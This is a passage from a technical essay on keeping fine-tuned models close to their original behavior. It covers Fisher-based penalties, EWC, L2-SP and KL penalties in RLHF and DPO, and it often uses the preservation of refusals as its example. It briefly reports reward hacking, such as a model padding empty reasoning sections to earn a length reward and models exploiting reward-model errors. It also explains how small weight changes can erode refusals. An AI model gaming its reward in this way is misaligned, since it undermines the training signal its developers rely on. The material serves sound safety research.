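*Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) gives the same expansion, and *Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) derives it by differentiating the KL twice. In *Revisiting Natural Gradient for Deep Networks*, Pascanu and Bengio (2013) use it to design training steps that all change the model's outputs by the same amount.

F has a row and a column for every weight. The diagonal entry F_ii is the average squared derivative of ln p with respect to weight i, and the other entries describe how changes in two weights reinforce or cancel each other. For a set of prompts, F is the average of the matrices for the individual prompts, so, like function distance, it depends on which prompts are in the set.

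The formula is easy to check on a model with one weight. Suppose the model can only refuse or comply, and its one weight, θ, is its score for refusing minus its score for complying. If it refuses with probability p, then g is 1 − p for a refusal and −p for compliance, so F = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p). At p = 0.9, F is 0.09. Under the formula, lowering θ by 0.1 gives a KL of ½ · 0.09 · 0.1² = 0.00045 nats. The exact value is 0.00046, or 0.00047 with the two models in the opposite order, so the order hardly matters for changes this small.

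### One strength for every direction

Replacing F with a multiple of the identity matrix, αI, turns the formula into (α/2)‖Δθ‖², which is the L2-SP penalty. L2-SP is therefore an approximate KL penalty that treats every direction in weight space as equally important to the outputs. Similarly, *Efficient Optimization of Variational Autoregressive Networks with Natural Gradient* (2024) points out that limiting the Euclidean length of training steps gives ordinary gradient descent, which amounts to using the identity as the Fisher matrix. *Second-Order Multi-Level Variance Correction for Modality Competition in Multimodal Models* (2026) writes the KL as ½‖F^(1/2)Δθ‖², which is half the squared length of the weight change after each direction is scaled according to its effect on the outputs.

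In a model with two weights and F = diag(100, 0.01), moving the first weight by 0.1 gives a KL of ½ · 100 · 0.1² = 0.5 nats. That is more than the 0.368 nats it took to lower a refusal rate from 90 to 50 percent in the earlier example. Moving the second weight by 0.1 gives only 0.00005 nats. L2-SP penalizes both moves equally, although the first produces 10,000 times the KL. The second weight would have to move by 10 to produce the same KL as the first.

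Changing α doesn't solve this. With α = 50, L2-SP gives an estimate of 0.25 nats for either move, which is correct as an average over random directions but wrong for both moves. Fine-tuning also moves the weights mainly in directions that lower the new task's loss, rather than in random ones. If the old behavior is sensitive to the same directions, as one account of how fine-tuning removes refusals proposes, the damage will be greater than the weight distance suggests.

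### The same function with different weights

Rescaling a network's weights, like Wang's reordering of hidden units, can move them a long way without changing the function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, show this with ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs max(0, z). The smallest example has two weights:

f(x) = a · max(0, w · x).

Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves f unchanged for every input. The weights (w, a) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) therefore give the same function, with zero KL between them, although they are √(9² + 0.9²), or about 9, apart.

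Fine-tuning from a fixed θ0 is unlikely to follow this path, because the loss is constant along it and the gradient never points that way. But the scaling of θ0 affects how much the output changes when the weights move in other directions. For a positive input, raising a by 0.1 raises the output by 10 percent if the weights start at (1, 1), but doubles it if they start at (10, 0.1). If the output is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, the KL is half the squared change in the output, so the same change in a produces 100 times as much KL from the second starting point. With x = 1, the diagonal entries of F at that point are 0.01 for w and 100 for a, as in the previous example. Two checkpoints that behave identically may therefore need different values of α, or different values for different layers.

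*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) notes that each hidden unit can have its own scaling factor, so a layer with 4,000 units has 4,000 independent ways to change its weights without changing its function. This rescaling is not exact for the smoother activation functions in many current language models, but it is still exact wherever two matrices have no activation function between them, as with the value and output matrices of attention or the two LoRA factors. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) notes that a measure unaffected by rescaling may still be affected by other changes that preserve the function.

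Computing function distance directly from the weights would correct for all of them. But Rannen Triki, Berman and Blaschko (2017) proved in *Function Norms and Regularization in Deep Networks* that this is NP-hard for ReLU networks of four or more layers, so no efficient exact method exists for such networks unless P = NP.

### Many small changes that add up

A large network's outputs can also change a lot when its weights change only slightly. Suppose a score is the sum of a million weights, each multiplied by an input of 1. Raising every weight by one millionth raises the score by 1, and the weight distance is √(1,000,000 · 0.000001²) = 0.001. Raising the score by 1 through a single weight would require a distance of 1, a thousand times as far. With n weights, the distance needed is 1/√n, so it shrinks as the network gets wider.

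If the score measures refusing relative to complying, lowering it by 1 reduces a refusal probability of 0.9 to 0.77. Random weight changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the score by only about 0.001. Training doesn't produce random changes, because the gradient determines which way the optimizer moves each weight to lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.00001, one typical step of Adam moves each weight ten times as far as this example requires. The effect is weaker in a real network, where inputs are not all equal to 1 and partly cancel.

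The theory of lazy training describes the limiting case. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, recount that Jacot and colleagues established it for infinitely wide networks, and that later work by Chizat, Oyallon and Bach extended it beyond them. In this regime, the weights move so little that the gradients of the outputs stay practically constant throughout training. The network then behaves like its linearized version,

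f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0) · (θ − θ0).

The outputs can nevertheless move all the way from the old answers to the new ones. How much training on one input x′ affects another input x depends on the neural tangent kernel,

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · ∇f(x′; θ0).

If this number is large for an invoice and a harmful request, training on the invoice also changes the model's response to the request, even if the weights move a very short distance.

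Rahimi Afzal and colleagues added a pull toward the pretrained weights when they used LoRA to fine-tune RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters. Like Tian and colleagues, they applied the pull only where further movement would raise the loss. On SST-2, which asks whether a movie review is positive, the trained parameters moved a distance of 2.52 without the pull, and the model scored 91.6 percent. With a pull strength of 1, they moved only 0.52, and the model scored 92.8 percent. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, a strength of 10 cut the distance from 0.96 to 0.35 while accuracy stayed at about 79.6 percent. Accuracy dropped clearly only at a strength of 50, to 89.3 percent on SST-2 and 74.6 percent on CoLA. Most of the movement was evidently unnecessary for learning the new task.

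They also prove an upper limit on how far the penalized model can depart from its linearized version. The experiments support the idea only loosely. On SST-2, the KL between those two models was 0.54 nats without the penalty, 0.58 at a penalty strength of 0.1, and 0.32 at a strength of 50. This KL compares the fine-tuned model with its linearized version, not with the pretrained model. A model can stay close to its linearized version while its outputs move far from the pretrained model's, because a linear function can be steep. Staying close to θ0 makes the approximation ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ more accurate, but it does not make F any smaller.

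### Small output changes that flip an answer

Even a small function distance can hide a change that users would notice. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful prompt with a refusal token with probability 0.55 and with a compliant one with probability 0.45, and fine-tuning swaps the two probabilities. The KL is

0.55 · ln(0.55/0.45) + 0.45 · ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.02 nats.

Many applications use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. With this method, the original model begins with a refusal every time and the fine-tuned model never does. In the example with a million weights, a distance of 0.0004 would be enough to cause this difference.

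A much larger KL can leave the greedy choice unchanged. If the probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.6, the KL is 0.46 nats, 23 times as large, but the model still begins with a refusal every time under greedy decoding. The greedy choice depends on which side of a threshold the probabilities fall, and KL doesn't measure how close they were to that threshold.

With random sampling, the same KL limits how much the probability of any outcome can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the limit is √(KL/2), which is 0.1 for a KL of 0.02. The refusal rate in the example falls from 55 to 45 percent, almost exactly the largest drop the inequality allows. This limit applies to a single prompt, so an average KL over many prompts doesn't guarantee it for each one.

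### Measured paths through weight space and function space

Benjamin and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to measure how the two distances relate during training. They recorded both distances between single training steps, between epochs (full passes through the data), and from the starting weights.

The same distance in weights went with a larger change in function early in training than it did later. The ratio of function distance to weight distance fell until around epoch 60, about when test error stopped improving, and then settled, though the weights and the function both kept changing. For most of training, the function tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved further. Distance from the starting weights and distance from the starting function still increased together, but the relationship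 between them changed during training.

The ratio also changed during training in networks without batch normalization and weight decay, and Benjamin and colleagues found similar trends on handwritten digits. All these networks started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a trained network, which is more like the late phase of training, when the ratio had settled. Weight distance may therefore be a steadier guide to changes in behavior during fine-tuning, and it can correlate with forgetting across similar runs. But the ratio from one model or dataset may not hold for another.

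### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a weight penalty that brings F back in. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed it for networks that learn several tasks one after another. With the same notation as for L2-SP, the loss is

J(θ) + (α/2) Σ F_ii (θ_i − θ0_i)²,

where θ0 holds the weights after the old task and F comes from the old task's data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs that are stiffer for weights that matter more to the old task. If a weight has F_ii = 100, the pull on it is 10,000 times as strong as on a weight with F_ii = 0.01 that has moved equally far.

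EWC also has a Bayesian interpretation. The Gaussian prior behind L2-SP has one variance for all weights, while EWC uses the old data to set a separate variance for each. The variance is large for weights that could take many values without making the old answers less probable, and small for weights that the old data constrain tightly. The resulting Gaussian, with F_ii as the inverse variance of weight i, approximates the uncertainty left after the old task and becomes the prior for the new one.

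Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed pattern for each new task. Plain gradient descent learned each new task but quickly forgot the previous ones. A uniform quadratic penalty reduced the forgetting considerably but kept the network from learning the new task properly. EWC learned the new task and retained the old ones. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) likewise found that replacing F with the identity matrix made EWC significantly worse.

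In a harder test, a single network learned ten Atari games in turn. Each game added at most 1 point to the total score, for play at human level or better. The total stayed below 1 without EWC. With it, the network learned to play several games, though it did not match ten separately trained networks.

The variant of L2-SP that Li and colleagues tested with Fisher information is the EWC penalty applied to the pretrained layers. It kept slightly more of the old task than plain L2-SP did:

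| New task | Old-task loss, L2-SP (points) | Old-task loss, with Fisher (points) | New-task accuracy, L2-SP (%) | New-task accuracy, with Fisher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 4.2 | 3.6 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 3.6 | 3.2 | 86.4 | 86.0 |

Li and colleagues had expected the Fisher version to do better on the new tasks as well. It didn't, so they recommended plain L2-SP, which is simpler. The Fisher version's improvement on the old tasks was only 0.4 to 0.6 points, and they report no error bars for it. The gap may have been much smaller than in the digit experiments because the new tasks were close to the old ones, which left less conflict for F to resolve, and because Li and colleagues chose the penalty strengths for accuracy on the new task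 rather than for retention.

Some evidence suggests that the Fisher matrix is also relevant to forgetting in language models. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.1-8B on medical text. When they selected the text by a standard loss-based score, the diagonal entries of F that were large in the pretrained model fell during training, while the small ones hardly changed. They interpret this as damage to the weights that the model's existing abilities depend on.

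To address this, they used F to choose the training documents. For TinyLlama, one billion tokens selected this way gave better medical performance and less forgetting than ten billion tokens with general text mixed in. The result doesn't prove that avoiding high-Fisher directions prevents forgetting, because the selection score is also higher for documents with large and varied gradients in those directions. A fall in F_ii also doesn't directly measure the loss of an ability.

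### Limits of the Fisher penalty

The full matrix F for a model with 7 billion weights would have about 49 billion billion entries, so EWC keeps only the diagonal. This leaves out the combined effect of changing many weights together, which is what makes wide networks sensitive. In the example with a million weights, suppose again that the output is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1. Every entry of F is then 1. For the move that raises the score by 1, the full formula gives ½ · 1² = 0.5 nats. The diagonal alone gives ½ · 1,000,000 · 0.000001² = 0.0000005 nats, which is too low by a factor of a million. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes a rank-1 matrix for diffusion models, which generate images. Such a matrix can represent one coordinated change of this kind.

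Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimate of F by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned the game Breakout. Fisher-shaped noise, which was smaller on weights with a large F_ii, did less harm than equal noise on all weights, so the diagonal does contain information about importance. They then added noise only to weights that, according to F, had no effect on the output, but the score still fell as much as it had with the Fisher-shaped noise. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

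The formula is also accurate only near θ0. In the one-weight model, lowering θ by 2.2 takes the refusal probability from 0.9 to 0.5. The formula predicts a KL of 0.217 nats for this change, but the true value is 0.368. The error is much larger if the model starts out more certain. At a refusal probability of 0.999, F is only 0.000999, and the formula predicts 0.024 nats for a fall to 0.5. The true KL is 0.685, almost 29 times as much. EWC may therefore do very little to protect the refusals of a model that almost always refuses, because small weight changes barely affect those refusals and F measures only the effect of small changes.

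Implementations of F also differ. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) explains that F is defined as an average over the old inputs and over the model's own predicted answers to them. Many implementations use the correct answers from the dataset instead, and popular libraries sum the gradients of a whole batch before squaring. If two examples in a batch have derivatives of 3 and −3 for some weight, the average of the squares is 9, but the square of the sum is zero.

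He tested how much this matters by training networks on CIFAR-10 two classes at a time. Final accuracy was 69.5 percent without EWC, 83.4 percent with the batch method, and 84.9 percent with the exact calculation. The exact calculation on only 500 examples gave 84.6 percent, so he recommends using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. On handwritten digits, the best accuracy was about the same for every method, but the batch method needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A penalty strength from another paper may therefore be useless without the code that computed F. For a language model, the exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, so sampling tokens from the model's own predictions is more practical.

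Benjamin and colleagues compared EWC with a penalty on output changes, computed on 1,024 stored examples, using eight shuffled-digit tasks. The output penalty preserved the first task better than EWC did, but not as well as synaptic intelligence, which weights each parameter by how much it contributed to lowering the loss during earlier training. Benjamin and colleagues tuned the strength of their own penalty but took the strength of EWC's penalty from its original publication, so EWC might have done better with tuning.

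An incorrect estimate of F can make the penalty ineffective. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) computed F from the gradients of the training loss, which are close to zero once training has converged. The resulting penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the loss on the data, too small to have any effect. The paper's solution was to compute F at epoch 10 of each training phase, but the network is still changing at that point. If a model predicts a number with some uncertainty, sampling outputs from its predicted distribution, as the definition of F requires, would avoid the problem.

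Finally, F depends on the inputs, and a company that downloads an open model rarely has the data that produced its behavior, so it has to choose its own prompts. Suppose it uses 1,000 prompts, only one of them harmful, and some weight affects only the answer to that prompt, where its F_ii is 100. Averaged over all the prompts, its F_ii is 0.1. A weight with an F_ii of 100 on every prompt gets a pull a thousand times as strong. If the company leaves out the harmful prompt, the first weight's F_ii is zero and EWC doesn't restrain it, whereas L2-SP would still pull it back. Adding a small constant to every F_ii combines the two penalties and keeps some pull on weights that don't affect the answers to the chosen prompts.

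## Penalizing change in outputs, as preference tuning does

EWC uses the weights to estimate how much a model's outputs will change, while preference tuning usually compares the outputs themselves. During training, a frozen reference model calculates its own probabilities for each answer, and a penalty grows with the KL divergence between the tuned model and the reference. For small weight changes, this is nearly the same as a penalty based on the full Fisher matrix, but unlike the Fisher penalty, it stays accurate when the changes are large.

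### The objective and its solution

For a given prompt in RLHF, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y, π0(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the reward model's score. Training tries to maximize

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π0),

where E is an average over answers drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The fine-tuned model comes first, so this is the reverse KL.

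If training could choose any probabilities it liked, the best ones would be

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β ln Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

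Suppose the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.9 and answer B with probability 0.1, A has reward 0 and B has reward 1, and β = 0.5. Then exp(r/β) is 1 for A and e² ≈ 7.39 for B. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.9 and 0.739, and dividing both by their sum gives 0.55 and 0.45. The probability of B has therefore risen from 10 to 45 percent, and any further rise would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. With β = 2, B would reach only 15 percent, while with β = 0.1 it would reach 99.96 percent. Only the ratio r/β matters, so a β from another project means little unless the rewards have the same scale.

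The formula also shows that if two answers to the same prompt have the same reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model. A model that chose a polite refusal three times as often as a blunt one will still do so if the reward model scores them equally. This holds exactly only at the ideal optimum. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can't adjust each probability separately.

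Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In the example, the prior favors A by 9 to 1 and the evidence favors B by 7.39 to 1, so the posterior odds of B are 7.39/9, or 0.82 to 1, which correspond to the 45 percent probability above. L2-SP also has a Bayesian interpretation, with a prior over weights instead of answers.

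Without the KL term, the optimum puts all the probability on whichever answer has the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect and training explored every possible answer. Training a model to write varied, fluent text therefore requires a term that keeps it close to the original distribution.

### Estimating the penalty token by token

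No program can add up the KL over every possible answer, so training estimates it from the answers that the model writes. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore gives the penalty at each token as approximately

β · (ln π(token) − ln π0(token)),

where both probabilities take the prompt and the preceding tokens into account. The reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the answer.

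A single estimate can be negative. For the model whose probability of refusing fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the difference in log-probability is ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, when it refuses and ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61, when it complies. Each happens half the time, so the reverse KL is their average, 0.51 nats.

β is usually fairly small. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a fixed β of 0.05 with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and lowered it to 0.0325 for its larger reward models. The lower value helped with the 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones, perhaps because a better reward model has fewer errors to guard against.

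Fixing β doesn't determine how far the model's outputs will move. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and let β vary, raising it by up to 2 percent per update when the KL was too high and lowering it when the KL was too low. Their targets were 6 nats for one writing task and 10 for another. The continuations were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats is about 0.4 nats per token.

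### The implicit penalty in DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same objective but avoids both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses the rearranged formula r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β ln Z, by which any model defines a reward function for which it is optimal.

They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the probability that a person prefers answer w to answer l is σ(r(w) − r(l)). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β ln Z is the same for both and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That is fortunate, because computing Z would require a sum over all possible answers. The loss for one labeled pair is

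−ln σ(β ln(π(w)/π0(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π0(l))).

At the start of training, π equals π0, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the rejected one, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to 0.626.

A larger β keeps the change smaller. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer w to l, so the log-odds are 1. The loss is then lowest when training has multiplied the ratio π(w)/π(l) by exp(1/β), which is 7.39 for β = 0.5, as in the earlier example, and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model, because the loss contains no KL term and training draws no new answers from the model.

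The implicit constraint is weaker than an explicit one in two ways. First, if the dataset has a single label for each pair, as is common, nothing in the data indicates that some people would have chosen differently. The loss then keeps falling as the two answers move further apart, and the main limits are the number of training steps and what the network can fit. Second, the loss depends only on the two answers in the pair. If the probability of w halves and that of l falls to a tenth, the loss improves, even though the model now gives both answers less often. That probability has moved to other answers, and the loss on this pair is the same whether those are better or worse.

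The reference model should resemble the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues use the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model when it is available. Otherwise, they first train a reference model on only the preferred answers to bring it closer to the data.

### Reasons for the penalty

The KL term came into sequence generation from control theory, before anyone used it with human preferences. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on existing melodies and then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of music theory. No set of rules fully captures what makes a melody good, and earlier methods let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the network trained on melodies and penalized the tuned network's KL divergence from it.

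They also tried a simpler method that added only the frozen network's log-probability to the reward. This favors likely notes, but its optimum is a single best sequence. The KL penalty has an extra term, −ln π, that rewards variety. The resulting melodies were more harmonious, and listeners rated them as more pleasing than those of the original network.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to GPT-2, a large language model, with rewards learned from human comparisons. They used it to encourage varied answers, to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to keep the text coherent and on topic, which their labelers were not asked to judge. One sample from a model they trained without the penalty contains the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

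An accident in the same project showed that the penalty can keep the reference model's fluency without keeping its usual choice of subject. A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model still stayed close to natural language. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

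OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), penalized KL divergence from the supervised fine-tuned model at every token, mainly to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. RLHF still made the model worse on several public language tests. Raising the penalty's coefficient, β, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD, two tests of reading comprehension. Using the pretrained GPT-3 model as the reference gave similar results.

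Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better. At one mixing strength, it reversed the declines on both tests with little loss of reward. The KL penalty applied to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. The pretraining text covered a far wider range of material, which probably explains much of the result.

### Over-optimization

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained to maximize its score will eventually exploit the errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, so they knew the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, then trained a language model to score well with a proxy.

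As the language model moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues plot both against d = √KL, since the KL grows with the square of a small change. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

d · (a − b ln d),

where the constant b depends on the size of the proxy. Larger proxies allowed more progress before the decline. The formula puts the peak at ln d = a/b − 1 and a return to the starting score at ln d = a/b. By the second point d has grown by a factor of e, and the KL by e², so the model has lost all its gains at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

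The gold model shared much of its architecture with the proxies, and human judges may behave differently. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score, even though these methods train no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' experiments as its closest empirical precedent.

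The KL penalty did not make training more efficient in these experiments, although over-optimization is the usual argument for using one. The gold score depended only on the KL the model had reached, with or without a penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run earlier would have. It also allowed a higher proxy score at the same KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO already restrains each update, which may have reduced the effect of an explicit penalty.

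The same KL can also represent different amounts of optimization. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or only 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 answers. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL to produce comparable progress and a comparable decline. Gao and colleagues add that a very small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behavior while keeping KL small.

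### When reward errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. They write the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. The probability of very large errors shrinks at least exponentially with their size in a light-tailed distribution, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. With heavy-tailed errors, a few answers can therefore have enormous rewards because of the error alone.

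If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL from the reference model is arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if the reference model's chance of giving an answer with a reward above t is 1/t², one answer in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that copies the reference model but gives one of these answers once in every 100,000 attempts has an average reward at least 10 higher, with a KL of only about 0.00015 nats. If the chance of exceeding t were exp(−t), which is light-tailed, raising the average by 10 would require a KL of at least 7.6 nats.

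The heavy-tailed policy rarely differs from the reference model, so its average true value hardly improves. Its high score comes almost entirely from errors in the reward. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences with extreme rewards, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would increase the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. The problem can't occur if the reward is bounded. However, the reassuring result assumes that errors are independent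 of true value, which they think is probably false in practice. They conclude that the KL term alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### Reasoning training without the penalty

In 2025, several groups removed the KL term when using reinforcement learning to train models on long reasoning problems. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system of this kind, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behavior without taking it far from where it started, while a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning can move a long way from its initial distribution. *DAPO* also replaces the learned reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. This removes the reward model's errors, which were the other main reason for the penalty, and a reward with only two values can't have heavy tails.

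The formula for π* shows how the penalty could limit gains in accuracy. With these rewards, it multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(2/β). If the reference model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and β = 0.5, the optimum solves it only about 36 percent of the time. This is a good argument for a weak penalty when the aim is to solve as many problems as possible, but it doesn't show that a model trained with a weak penalty keeps its other abilities.

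Experiments that compared training with and without the penalty got different results:

- *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in reasoning work. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 53.4 percent with the penalty and 54.0 percent without it.
- *APO* (2025), which trained models on both images and text, found that removing the penalty sped up learning at first. Later in training, performance on a visual mathematics test began to decline without the penalty, while it kept rising with it. The model trained with the penalty was also consistently better on general tests.
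- In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent this.

A limit on how far rewards could move the model can't explain the last result. With β = 0.0001, a difference of 1 in reward multiplies the odds by e to the power 10,000. In theory, a penalty that weak still keeps the reference model's proportions among equally rewarded answers, and it may also make training more stable. The same paper found that rules don't prevent reward hacking either, since its model learned to add empty reasoning sections, which earned a reward for length.

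Of the three comparisons, only *APO* tested more than reasoning, and it alone found that removing the penalty clearly made the model worse. None of them measured refusals, so a mathematics model's good results without a KL term are weak evidence that the company can leave the term out when training its assistant on internal documents and still preserve its safety behavior.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a more recent version of the model. The model then stays close to each new reference, but its total distance from the original has no fixed limit. If every round reached its optimum with the same rewards, five rounds with β = 0.5 would give the same output probabilities as one round with β = 0.1. In the two-answer example, the probability of B would rise to 99.96 percent after five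 rounds with β = 0.5, compared with 45 percent after one. Someone using this method to preserve an aligned model's behavior would need to keep the original checkpoint and measure the distance from that as well.

### Where the likeness to L2-SP ends

A KL penalty and L2-SP are both quadratic for small weight changes. For larger changes, the KL penalty also depends on which of the two models comes first, while L2-SP is the same in either order.

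Suppose a reference model adds a safety warning to 1 percent of its answers, and fine-tuning reduces this to one in a million. The forward KL is 0.082 nats, but the reverse KL is only 0.010. If a behavior instead rises from one in a million to 1 percent, the two values swap. The reverse KL in the RLHF objective therefore penalizes the loss of a rare behavior less than the appearance of a new one. Estimating it from the fine-tuned model's own answers adds to the problem, because a warning that the model has practically stopped giving will almost never appear in a sample.

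A KL penalty also doesn't measure how the weights moved. Wang's shuffled network block had very different weights but the same outputs, so its KL penalty would be zero. This helps when a model can learn its new task by moving far through weight space without disturbing its answers. But the KL is also close to zero when the weight changes affect only prompts outside the sample. An L2-SP penalty would at least show that the weights had moved.

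Even prompts inside the sample may get little protection, because training averages the KL over all of them. If the probability of refusing a prompt falls from 99 to 1 percent, the KL on that prompt is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats,

in either order. That is a very large change. If the prompt is one in a thousand and the other answers stay the same, the average is 0.0045 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.0002 units of reward, so even a tiny gain elsewhere would outweigh it. Yet the same average could also describe a model that had changed slightly on every prompt, by at most about 5 percentage points for any outcome.

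If one prompt in a thousand is of this kind, a random sample of 500 has a 61 percent chance of containing none, and the measured KL would then be zero. The choice of prompts matters just as much when developers use a KL penalty to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on flawed data from a narrow domain.

### A penalty computed on translation data

Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, show how much this can matter in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an aligned chat model, on a million examples of translation between Spanish and English. They measured translation quality, the average score on eight general tests, and whether the model still followed instructions about a translation, such as making it formal, changing the grammatical gender, or shortening it.

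One of their methods added the exact KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and a frozen copy of the original, computed on the translation data. Other methods used EWC, Tian and colleagues' selective projection decay, or extra training examples.

| Method | Translation quality (COMET) | General tests | Translation instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Fine-tuning with no protection | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
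| KL penalty on translation data | 86.9 | 57.8 | 32.1 |
| EWC with general data | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Selective projection decay | 86.8 | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| Added general and instruction examples | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| The same, with instructions worded differently | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

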